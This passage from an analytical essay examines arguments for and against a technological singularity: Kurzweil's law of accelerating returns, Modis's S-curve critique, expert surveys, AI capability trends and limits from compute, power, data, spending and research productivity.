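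AI companies have an even plainer interest. A company that spends heavily on training models years before it expects a profit can raise more money if investors believe that the winning company will own the last invention people ever need to make. But there is little evidence that this incentive explains the spread of the idea, and most of it consists of accusations by opponents. Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, accuses some chief executives of exaggerating the dangers, but Fisher and Severini quote him as alleging a different motive, that they want regulations to keep out new competitors. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that people in policy circles often dismiss AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while scientists and engineers at the big technology companies pursue it as "an entirely serious goal".

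The order of events also counts against fundraising as the original cause. Good and Vinge were not selling shares, and the idea was decades old before AI companies began to raise billions. The need for money may help explain why the idea became so prominent in the 2020s. The claim deserves extra scrutiny when it comes from a company seeking investors, but the company's financial motive does not make it false.

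### Surveys of experts

Bostrom rejected the arguments of the enthusiasts Vinge and Kurzweil in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to make the risks of advanced AI a respectable subject. He relied instead on surveys of experts, from which he concluded that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century and might soon lead to superintelligence. Fisher and Severini think the surveys reintroduced the idea of the singularity and made it look more scientific.

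They focus on a survey that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller conducted in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports a 31 percent response rate among the 549 people invited from four groups.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| Two conferences on AGI in Oxford, 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65% |
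| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% |

Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences in the first two rows of the table, which supplied 115 of the 170 replies (68 percent). Fisher and Severini suspect that people who answer questions about when human-level AI will arrive already take the topic seriously. Müller and Bostrom had noted this problem themselves.

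The selection of respondents affected the results, but more for some questions than others. The typical respondent from the AGI conferences gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do most jobs by 2040, while the other three groups gave dates from 2048 to 2050 for the same odds. Because the AGI group was so large, the date for the whole sample was also 2040. A more balanced sample might have given a date up to ten years later, still around the middle of the century. The groups differed much more on the question that matters most for the singularity, which was how likely superintelligence would be within 30 years of such machines. The AGI group's median answer was 90 percent, and the most-cited authors' was 50 percent.

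The survey is more credible because many who attended the 2011 conference were critical of large claims about AI, including one of the main speakers, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for attacking them. The invitation also urged people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the survey was futile or misguided, as the appendix by Müller and Bostrom shows. But nobody knows what the 71 most-cited authors who didn't reply would have said.

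Fisher and Severini also make a bolder claim, that the respondents probably got their expectations from Vinge and Kurzweil. If so, Bostrom's survey measured the influence of the writers he wanted to replace. This is conjecture, because nobody asked the respondents where their dates came from. Müller and Bostrom cite a much older poll that counts somewhat against it. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie published the views of 67 British and American computer scientists, more than a third of whom expected computers with adult human intelligence within 50 years. Vinge's first article on the singularity came a decade later, so computer scientists could evidently reach such expectations without him.

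More recent surveys have dealt with part of the problem. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to more than 18,000 researchers who had published at major conferences, most of whom had no connection with the organisers. But the response rate was low, so those who replied may still not be representative of those invited.

### Religious hope

In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan, the invited sceptic at the Singularity Summit in San Jose, debated Kurzweil in front of hundreds of believers. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls that he then thought of them as harmless people who were too clever to worship God and worshipped technology instead, in the hope of living forever. He now finds the movement frightening and recommends *More Everything Forever* (2025), in which Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, examines the hopes for superintelligence, immortality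 and space colonies. Horgan says the book helped him see the movement as a product of capitalism. In his view, the movement's leaders want money and power, as the robber barons did, but also want more intelligence and longer lives.

Kurzweil uses religious language. He has called the singularity our "destiny" and expects intelligence to spread from Earth until it fills the universe. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet". The essayist Megan O'Gieblyn, whom Fisher and Severini cite, finds strong similarities between the singularity and the ideas of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who thought that evolution was leading towards union with God. She also suggests that the two may be historically linked.

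Some of the pessimists have come up with something like a hell. In a thought experiment known as Roko's basilisk, a future superintelligence tortures anyone who imagined it but did nothing to help create it. According to Boston Review, its inventor meant it as an incentive to donate to research on friendly AI. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it on his website, which made people more curious.

These parallels show that belief in the singularity resembles religion, but not that a longing for immortality causes it. A researcher could test that claim by checking whether the people who fear death most are also the most likely to expect the singularity. Horgan offers no such evidence, so the explanation remains conjecture. Fear of death also can't be the whole explanation, because it is nearly universal and belief in the singularity is rare. And the religious reading is a little too easy to apply,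 because hope of paradise and fear of the apocalypse count equally as evidence for it.

Kurzweil replies that he bases his forecasts on data about computing, and the only way to answer him is to examine the data. The Big Bang theory turned out to be right, though some physicists distrusted it partly because Georges Lemaître, who first proposed a version of it, was a Catholic priest.

### Forecasts that came true

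People may also have believed the story because some of its predictions came true, which would partly justify the belief. In the 1980s Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997. Successes like this are easy to remember, so a fair judgment of his record has to count his failed predictions too.

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the AI forecasting researcher Stuart Armstrong took the forecasts for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, divided them into 172 statements, and asked nine volunteers to judge them. Of the statements they judged, the volunteers rated 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers rated 30 percent true and 57 percent false. Kurzweil himself had counted 127 of 147 forecasts as correct. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was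 an acceptable forecaster but very bad at judging his own accuracy.

The same book's forecasts for 2019 were less accurate. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that volunteers judged 24 percent of them true or weakly true and 67 percent false or weakly false. Many of the failures concerned virtual reality. Kurzweil had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the caller was in the room.

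Both percentages are difficult to interpret because some forecasts are much harder to get right than others. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored one out of two even though he was wrong about intelligent roads. Nobody has graded other forecasters from 1999 on the same questions, so his score can't be compared with theirs. His record is better than his harshest critics would expect, but not good enough to explain why anyone would trust his date of 2045 for the singularity.

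Progress in AI since 2022 probably changed more minds. In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put the chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad before the end of 2025 at 2.3 percent. AI reached it in July 2025. Williams contrasts them with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects superintelligence soon. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario for AI development up to 2026, which Williams thinks has held up surprisingly well. Williams also reports that others have independently verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced in November 2026.

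Williams has chosen a forecast that sceptics got wrong and one that a believer got right, and Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 would have suggested a different conclusion. One event that forecasters thought very unlikely doesn't discredit them either, since about one in forty such events should happen. But this error matters more because it was one of many in the same direction. Critics had repeatedly said that AI systems could not do things that the systems soon did.

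It's less clear what people changed their minds about. Horgan says he now takes the singularity seriously because of ChatGPT and because the singularity's advocates have become close to President Trump. He still calls it a fantasy, but he takes the movement's power seriously. Williams is closer to being persuaded. He accepts that AI is heading in the direction believers predicted, and that sceptics must allow that believers may be right. He still doubts that AI will improve itself as fast as they expect, or change the world as suddenly.

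## The law of accelerating returns and the S-curve objection

Kurzweil's dates depend on the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, presents technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which each stage makes the tools for the next. His argument has five premises:

1. Each method of doing a job follows an S-curve.
2. A new method takes over before the old one stalls.
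3. Each new method improves faster than the last.
4. This holds for technology as a whole, not just for computers.
5. It will continue until machines surpass people.

Kurzweil calls a method such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip a "paradigm". Hardly anyone disputes that progress from a single method levels off, and Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster and Kurzweil's most persistent critic, insists on it. The two men disagree about what happens when one S-curve follows another.

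### The feedback in Kurzweil's model

Kurzweil gives a small mathematical model for computing. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power:

V = aW and W' = bV

Together these give W' = abW, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds N, the amount people spend on computing, which also grows exponentially. The equation becomes W' = abNW, so the growth rate of knowledge rises with spending, producing the "double" exponential.

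The final formula in the essay contains a small error. Its exponent grows with the square of time, which doesn't produce a double exponential. The error doesn't affect the curve Kurzweil fits to the data, which is a double exponential. On that curve, the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every four years in 1900, every 14 or 15 months in 2000 and every eight months in 2050.

Critics can attack two of the model's assumptions. The first is that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, which would be false if good ideas became harder to find. The second is that spending grows exponentially for as long as the acceleration lasts.

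### The record of computing

Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. The machines span five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his figures, speed per thousand dollars doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

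The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had picked machines to fit the curve he wanted. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil replied that adding more machines only made the trend clearer, and asked whether anyone believed a device from 1901 could compete with one from 2001. This is a good answer about the choice of machines, but computing may still be an unusual technology.

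In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist William Nordhaus independently measured the growth in computing performance, starting from clerks who calculated by hand. He found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure, or 41 to 46 doublings. Growth on that scale supports Kurzweil, but Nordhaus also found a major break around the Second World War, when electronic machines arrived. A slow trend followed by a fast one looks much like continuous acceleration on a chart, but it may reflect one exceptional change that will not recur.

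In *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues examined six long data series on storage, data transmission and computation. In all six, they could reject plain exponential growth in favour of growth with shrinking doubling times. The premise that progress gets faster therefore has decent support for information technology up to about the time Kurzweil wrote. Nagy and colleagues questioned whether such trends could last.

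It has held up less well since then. Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023. Adjusted for inflation, $1,000 in 2001 was worth about $1,700 in 2023, enough to buy Nvidia's RTX 4090, then the fastest consumer graphics card. It can do about 8 × 10¹³ standard calculations per second, or roughly 6.6 × 10¹⁴ of the less precise kind that neural networks use. Even the higher figure is only about one-thirtieth of Kurzweil's forecast.

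That is about five doublings, which would take a little over four years on Kurzweil's curve. But the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that graphics processors' performance per dollar was doubling only about every two and a half years. At that pace, five doublings take more than twelve years. The target also varies. In Kurzweil (2006), *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, the estimates for simulating the brain range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶, and the graphics card is already well above the lower one.

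Kurzweil's premise that a successor arrives in time has held up better, although the successor was not the one he expected. In 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would replace it. Engineers do now stack memory chips, but nobody sells a nanotube computer. The more important change came around 2005, when processor clock speeds almost stopped rising because faster chips ran too hot. Designers turned to chips that do many calculations at once, and graphics processors proved very well suited to neural networks. Programs that must run their steps in order gained much less, so whether the successor arrived in time depends on what the computer is used for.

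### From computers to everything else

Computing is a poor guide to technology as a whole if most other technologies improve slowly. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and electronics, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). Costs mostly fell roughly exponentially. The learning curve, which Rhines thinks lies behind Moore's law, predicted costs slightly better than Moore's law did, but the two were hard to tell apart because production was also growing exponentially.

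The difference matters a good deal for Kurzweil. If cost falls with time, the trend can continue however much people buy, but if it falls with production, the decline stops being exponential when production stops growing exponentially.

Rates of improvement also differ greatly between technologies. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Farmer and François Lafond studied 53 technologies and found that the cost of solar panels had been falling by about 10 percent a year, while transistors improved several times faster. The inflation-adjusted price of coal had shown no lasting fall in more than a century. Databases like these probably make technological progress look faster than it is, because people keep long cost records for products that succeed.

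Kurzweil has narrowed his claim. In 2001 he wrote that the law applied to "all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process". In his 2012 reply to Modis, he limits the law to the price-performance and capacity of information technologies, and dismisses economic output, cars and nuclear power as irrelevant to it. The narrower law is easier to defend, but it no longer shows that medicine, energy or manufacturing will accelerate unless they first become information technologies. Gene sequencing has largely done so, but power stations still take years to build.

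### When an S-curve looks like an exponential

As in the earlier example, an exponential and an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 both start at 1, but here they double every year at first instead of every two years.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve | Growth of the S-curve over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 89% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 49% |

After seven years, the S-curve's annual growth has slowed from 100 percent to 89 percent. A careful observer might notice this, but a measurement error of 10 percent would hide it. After ten years, the S-curve is only half as high as the exponential.

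Raising the ceiling tenfold, to 10,000, delays the same slowdown by only 3.3 years at one doubling a year, because a tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings. Kurzweil estimated in 2012 that the laws of physics left room for computing to improve by a factor of trillions. A trillionfold improvement is about 40 doublings, which would take 40 years at one doubling a year, or a century at one every two and a half years.

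Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, uses this arithmetic to estimate the ceiling. The two curves differ by 15 percent when the S-curve has reached about 13 percent of its ceiling, so only a sevenfold increase remains at that point. He then argues that a growth process can't seriously affect society before it reaches about a tenth of its final size. If both claims are right, anything that is already changing the world can grow by at most a factor of 10 or 15.

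The first claim is mathematically sound, but it gives only a minimum for the ceiling. If the data still fit an exponential, the ceiling is at least seven times higher, and it could be seven million times higher. Only the claim about seedlings implies an upper limit, and computing is a clear exception to that claim. Computers had transformed banking, science and warfare by 1980, when a leading processor had fewer than 100,000 transistors.

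Modis also tested his method on Moore's law. He thought three more generations of chips might raise transistor counts to at most eight times the 2012 level. Intel's Poulson processor, which he marked on his chart, had 3.1 billion transistors, so the ceiling would have been about 25 billion. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion on two joined chips, or 104 billion on each. These chips are larger and of a different type, so the comparison isn't exact, but those differences can't explain such a large gap. The doubling time did lengthen to about two and a half years, as an S-curve would suggest.

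### Modis's own forecasts

Modis has made some successful forecasts. He fitted an S-curve to American AIDS deaths up to 1988, when many people expected the epidemic to grow without limit, and predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3 percent of all deaths. The share stayed close to his curve in the following years until new drugs reduced it.

His forecast for the internet was much less accurate. He fitted an S-curve to the early figures and concluded that use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population. Fisher and Severini put US use at around 92 percent and still rising. For the world outside the United States and the European Union, he expected a ceiling of 33 percent within ten years. According to the International Telecommunication Union, about two-thirds of the world's people were online by 2022, so the share in those countries was nearly double his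 ceiling.

Modis had hedged by saying that Africa, China and India would eventually grow by a large factor after a lull. Fisher and Severini add that he regarded the 72 percent as notional. In one sense he was right about the curve's shape, because the share of people online can't exceed 100 percent and has to level off somewhere. But he was wrong about the ceiling, which a forecaster needs to know.

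He also forecast that American economic growth would slow progressively from 2013, but inflation-adjusted output grew by about 2.4 percent a year between 2012 and 2024. That was faster than in the previous twelve years, which included a severe recession.

Kurzweil replies that Modis attacks a position he never held. He agrees that every paradigm follows an S-curve, but his claim is about the succession of paradigms. He says the number of internet users isn't a basic measure, because "obviously the number of people doing anything is going to saturate." He would instead count the bits transmitted, or the bits that a dollar buys. He also says the number of transistors on a chip isn't basic, since it belongs to only one paradigm. This answers most of Modis's examples, but it also makes the law harder to test, because when a measure levels off, Kurzweil can say that it described only one paradigm.

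Modis thinks the chain of small S-curves itself follows a larger S-curve. In his calculations, the small curves last longest near the middle of the large one and get shorter as it approaches its ceiling. He imagines a worker on a computer maker's loading dock who notices that the product names on the boxes change three times as often as before. The worker could conclude that the technology was about 87 percent exhausted.

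Kurzweil would take the same boxes as a sign of acceleration. Both readings are possible, so the speed at which new products appear can't settle the dispute. An observer has to measure how much each product improves on the last.

Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, adds that successive S-curves have slow periods between them, in which things "regroup and reorganize themselves". American oil production, one of his examples of a process with a ceiling, fits this rather well. It fell for decades before shale drilling more than doubled it between 2008 and 2024. But these slow periods do not support his argument that growth has a ceiling. If a new curve can follow every ceiling after a pause, a ceiling shows when to expect a pause but not where growth will end.

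In his comment on Modis's chapter, Vinge asks what level of computing and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will reach it. An S-curve that levels off far above that point would still allow a singularity in his sense. Exponential growth would not produce one by 2045 if it took two centuries to get there. To rule out superhuman machines, Modis would have to show that progress will level off below the required point, and he doesn't show this.

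### Milestones and hindsight

Kurzweil also plots major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, by how long ago each happened and how long the next one took to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, and the events fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present.

Anyone can produce such a line by remembering recent events better than old ones. Suppose a historian picks one great event from each of 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between events shrink from 900,000 years to 90, each a tenth of the one before, so history appears to accelerate towards the historian's own lifetime. A monk who did the same in 1400 would have seen the same acceleration towards his own time.

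Kevin Drum, a journalist, extended Kurzweil's line to show that it always makes a singularity seem near, and the writer Kevin Kelly used the result in an essay. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid". He said that a forecaster may extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear, and only after checking that new paradigms are available. He wrote that the chart's sole purpose was to show that acceleration had occurred, which is what the hindsight objection disputes.

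Modis collected much of the data behind the chart, and he acknowledges its defects. He gathered 302 milestones from 15 timelines and grouped them into 28 clusters. Only 12 of the timelines were independent. One consisted of his own guesses, another had no dates until he supplied them, and a third came from a biology professor's class assignment. At the end of his chapter, he recalls being told that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He asks whether Edison would have agreed, and wonders whether fading memory could explain the whole pattern.

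Hindsight probably can't explain all of the apparent acceleration. Archaeological finds show that people made the same general kind of stone hand axe for more than a million years. Forgotten inventions may fill some of the gaps in the Stone Age, but not enough to make it as eventful as the twentieth century. The hindsight objection is much stronger against claims about the past hundred years, where a forecaster has to decide whether the smartphone matters as much as the transistor.

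Modis nonetheless used the milestones for forecasting. He assumed that they were all equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Halving the gap therefore doubles the change. He fitted two curves to the results and got these dates for the next milestones:

| | Next | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
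| S-curve fit | 2033 | 2078 | 2146 | 2270 | 2515 |
| "Exponential" fit | 2009 | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 |

Under the second fit, milestones arrive every six days by 2022, and change becomes infinite within a year after that. In an update to his forecasts, Modis reports that, by his reckoning, none of the milestones due by 2018 appeared. But the curve that failed was a hyperbola rather than an exponential in time, because each gap between milestones was a little less than half the one before. Kurzweil rules out a hyperbola.

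A fairer test uses Kurzweil's own statement that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. Modis dates one milestone to about 1950 (nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor) and the next to about 1995 (the internet and the human genome). If the rate doubled every ten years from 1950, and it took those 45 years to produce one new milestone, there should have been about seven more between 1995 and 2025. Artificial intelligence is an obvious candidate, and gene editing and the smartphone are arguable ones, but it is hard to find seven. The test is crude because it is calibrated on a single gap, but it counts against the broad version of Kurzweil's law.

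Modis has also had to revise his alternative forecast. He had expected AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering to arrive as a cluster around 2033. A journal published his review of the forecast in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and the version posted as Modis (2024) still gives the dates 2033 and 2078. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as the latest milestone and expects the next one around 2050 to 2052. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates AI to 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast. He now puts nanotechnology and bioengineering in the group due around 2050.

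Ten years isn't a bad error for a method this rough. A bigger problem is that the new fit has no data for the decline it predicts. Modis fitted the curve to the first 13 milestones, and it puts the peak of change between the 13th, the internet, and the 14th, AI. Every point he used therefore lies on the way up, and his correlation of 0.98 shows only that the curve follows the rise well.

The evidence of a slowdown rests on the last few gaps between milestones, which by Modis's dates are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The slowdown depends partly on dating AI to 2023. Many researchers would choose 2012, when a neural network won a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The last gap would then be 17 years, and the gaps would again be shrinking about as fast as they did in the nineteenth century. The earlier dates are no firmer. In Modis's 2012 list, *Homo sapiens* appears 555,000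 years ago and people tame fire 230,000 years later. In the 2026 list, fire comes first, 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* appears 400,000 years after it.

Modis supports the curve with an analogy from physics. Cream on top of coffee is simple to describe, and so is a fully mixed cup, but the swirls in between are complex. He thinks society may now be at the swirling stage. The analogy explains how complexity could rise and fall, but nobody has measured how well mixed society is. In 2012 he also inferred from the symmetry of his curve that the universe is halfway through its life, with about 15 billion years to go, but a curve based on a list of things that people consider important can't plausibly show how long the universe will last.

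### Two forecasts that have expired

A long trend extrapolated to an exact date can be tested when that date arrives, and the dates for two famous trends have passed. Henry Adams's trend is the weaker of the two. Fisher and Severini report his date of 2025 but not how he calculated it. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), Adams divided history into phases and supposed that each lasted the square root of the previous phase's length in years. The mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the electrical phase would last about 17 years and the "ethereal" phase about four, bringing thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted 400 years instead, the next two would last 20 and 4.5 years, and thought would reach its limit in about 2025.

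Adams's square-root rule fails regardless of the historical evidence, because its result depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so the same rule would make the electrical phase last five years instead of 17. Adams also got a final date only because he stopped applying the rule. If the phases continued, they would shrink towards one year each, and their total length would grow without limit.

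The forecast by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot is far better. In *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, which *Science* published in 1960, they fitted a formula to estimates of the world's population over about two thousand years:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. The curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, and it reaches infinity in mid-November 2026. The three researchers explained the shape by arguing that people cooperate against natural hazards, so a larger population grows at a faster rate. The date was partly a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

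| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

Fifteen years after publication, world population was still ahead of the formula's prediction. But the growth rate had already peaked, at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s, and it has since fallen below 1 percent. On 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people. Growth stopped following the hyperbola because people in one country after another chose to have fewer children, not because food or space ran out. A forecaster could not have foreseen that choice from two thousand years of population figures.

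An S-curve would not necessarily have done better. Modis fits one to recent population growth and gets about 9 billion people by 2040, close to what the United Nations expects. In 2012 he also fitted one to population figures since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1,750 billion in the year 2700. He gave that number an uncertainty of up to 75 percent and didn't take it very seriously. Still, his ceiling changed by a factor of nearly 200 depending on when the data began.

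Kurzweil could fairly object that population isn't an information technology, and that he looks for the paradigms that will sustain a trend before he extends it. But von Foerster and his colleagues also had a mechanism, and it seemed reasonable in 1960.

### What current AI trends show

Measures of AI itself are more relevant to the singularity than transistors or population, but they cover only a few years. METR's estimates of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which it calls time horizons, start with systems from 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, has a horizon of at least 16 hours. So far, the doubling time has shrunk, which is the kind of acceleration that Kurzweil's law predicts.

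METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours, the range most relevant to this dispute, are unreliable because its task set contains too few long tasks. In March 2026 it also corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered its estimates for recent systems by up to a fifth. The tasks come mostly from software work, where a computer can check the answer. An employer may also have little use for a system that fails half the time, and would want to know the horizon at a much higher success rate.

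The worked example shows that such data are weak evidence about a ceiling. Suppose 16 hours is 11 percent of the highest horizon that present methods can reach. The ceiling would then be about 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks. The record so far would fit that ceiling and one of 140 years about equally well.

A test with a top score of 100 percent always produces an S-curve, because scores have to flatten even if the systems keep improving. Epoch tries to avoid this problem in its Capabilities Index by combining many tests of different difficulty on one scale.

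| System | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra it rose about 16 points a year, with no sign of levelling off and little sign of further acceleration. Like Nordhaus's chart, Epoch's looks like two straight lines joined at a bend. Since index points have no natural size, a straight line on this scale can't show whether intelligence is growing exponentially.

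One plausible cause of the bend fits Kurzweil's argument. Until 2024, most progress came from training larger models on more text. OpenAI then released o1, the first widely used "reasoning" model, which learned by trial and error to work through a problem in many steps before answering. The older method was showing signs of reaching its limits, and the new one took over without a noticeable lull. But the new method arrived five months after Epoch's date for the bend, so it can't be the whole explanation.

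### Power, chips, data and money

Epoch estimates that the computation used to train the leading AI models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, mostly because companies bought more chips and ran them for longer, rather than because the chips improved. Whether capabilities keep improving at the pace of the past few years therefore depends partly on how long companies can keep multiplying these inputs.

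In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch examined four possible limits on the growth of AI training runs: electric power, chip production, data and the delays inside very large computers. They concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Power was the tightest constraint, followed by the supply of chips, which depends on a few factories for advanced packaging and memory. By their estimate, the physical limits allow several more years of growth at the recent pace, but not several more decades.

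The power demand of AI data centres illustrates the S-curve objection. In September 2026 Epoch ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest working AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. If the largest site's power demand doubled every year, in nine years it would use about as much electricity as the whole United States does now. Developers can spread the work over many sites, and chips do more with each watt every year, but power stations still take years to build.

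Data may run short sooner. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch, estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Models can learn from text that other models write, but Fisher and Severini cite research on "model collapse", in which a system trained repeatedly on its own output gets worse. Reasoning models partly avoid this in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check their answers and discard the wrong ones. It is less clear how a computer could check a history essay or a business plan.

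The most direct limit on Kurzweil's model is money, because his double exponential requires spending to grow by a constant percentage. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025. At that growth rate, they would invest about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of the present American economy, and more than the entire present economy by 2033. Spending growth has to slow well before then, and in Kurzweil's equations, growth in computing would fall back to an ordinary exponential once spending stopped rising.

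Modis expected demand to be the limit instead. He thought people would stop wanting more computing power, just as they stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators. There is no sign of that yet, with $725 billion invested in a single year.

Better software could keep progress going after the hardware slows. Kurzweil quotes an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel, who found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

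If algorithms kept improving at that rate while the supply of hardware stayed fixed, developers would still get almost three times as much out of the same machines each year. But researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments on those machines, so a freeze on hardware would probably slow software progress too, unless AI systems took over enough of the research to make up for it.

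## Diminishing returns to research and economic bottlenecks

If good ideas become harder to find, contrary to Kurzweil's equations, progress may look smooth only because the effort put into research is growing fast. Economists also doubt that fast progress in computing would speed up everything else, since most of the economy depends on more than computing.

### Progress per researcher

The standard evidence for diminishing returns to research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 1,000 researchers once produced growth of 2 percent a year, and it now takes 4,000 to produce the same 2 percent, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending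 by the wage of a highly educated worker, so the figure includes spending on laboratory equipment as well as staff.

Moore's law is their best-known case. The density of transistors on a chip has grown by about 35 percent a year since the early 1970s, doubling every two years. But each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did at the start, so research productivity fell by almost 7 percent a year. The industry kept to the schedule in its roadmaps by adding researchers.

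Farming also seems to show diminishing returns to research. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have roughly doubled since 1960, at a fairly steady pace, but research to improve corn and soybean seeds grew about 23-fold between 1969 and 2009.

The medical evidence is more mixed. Research effort on new drugs has risen about ninefold since 1970, while research productivity has fallen to about a fifth of its 1970 level. For cancer, Bloom and his colleagues compared the years of life saved with the number of published clinical trials. In the mid-1980s, each trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 this had fallen to little more than one. However, research productivity against cancer had risen in the decade before the mid-1980s. Ideas in a young field can get easier to find for a while, perhaps because one discovery leads to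 several others.

Across the American economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of about 41, or by half every 13 years. This figure is weaker evidence than the case studies, because some of the research went into inventing new products, which productivity statistics measure poorly. The case studies avoid that problem by following one product at a time, and they mostly show the same decline.

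The economist Brad DeLong, in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, accepted the numbers but asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. The choice of benchmark makes a large difference for chips. Doubling the transistors on Intel's first processor, in 1971, meant adding about 2,300, while doubling them on a typical processor of 2014 meant adding some 2.5 billion, about a million times as many. There were 18 times as many researchers by then, so measured by transistors added, each was roughly 60,000 times as productive as a researcher in 1971.

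DeLong's question is fair, but it doesn't help Kurzweil much. Kurzweil claims that growth is exponential, so a constant percentage growth rate is the right benchmark for him, and the effort needed to sustain that rate has clearly been rising.

### When machines do the research

Harder ideas do not by themselves bring progress to a halt. In the simplest model, A is the level of technology, g is its growth rate and L is the research effort:

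g = dLA^(−b)

The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and the constant d only sets the scale. If b is 0, ideas don't get harder to find, and doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. If b is 1, each doubling of technology halves the percentage growth a researcher can produce.

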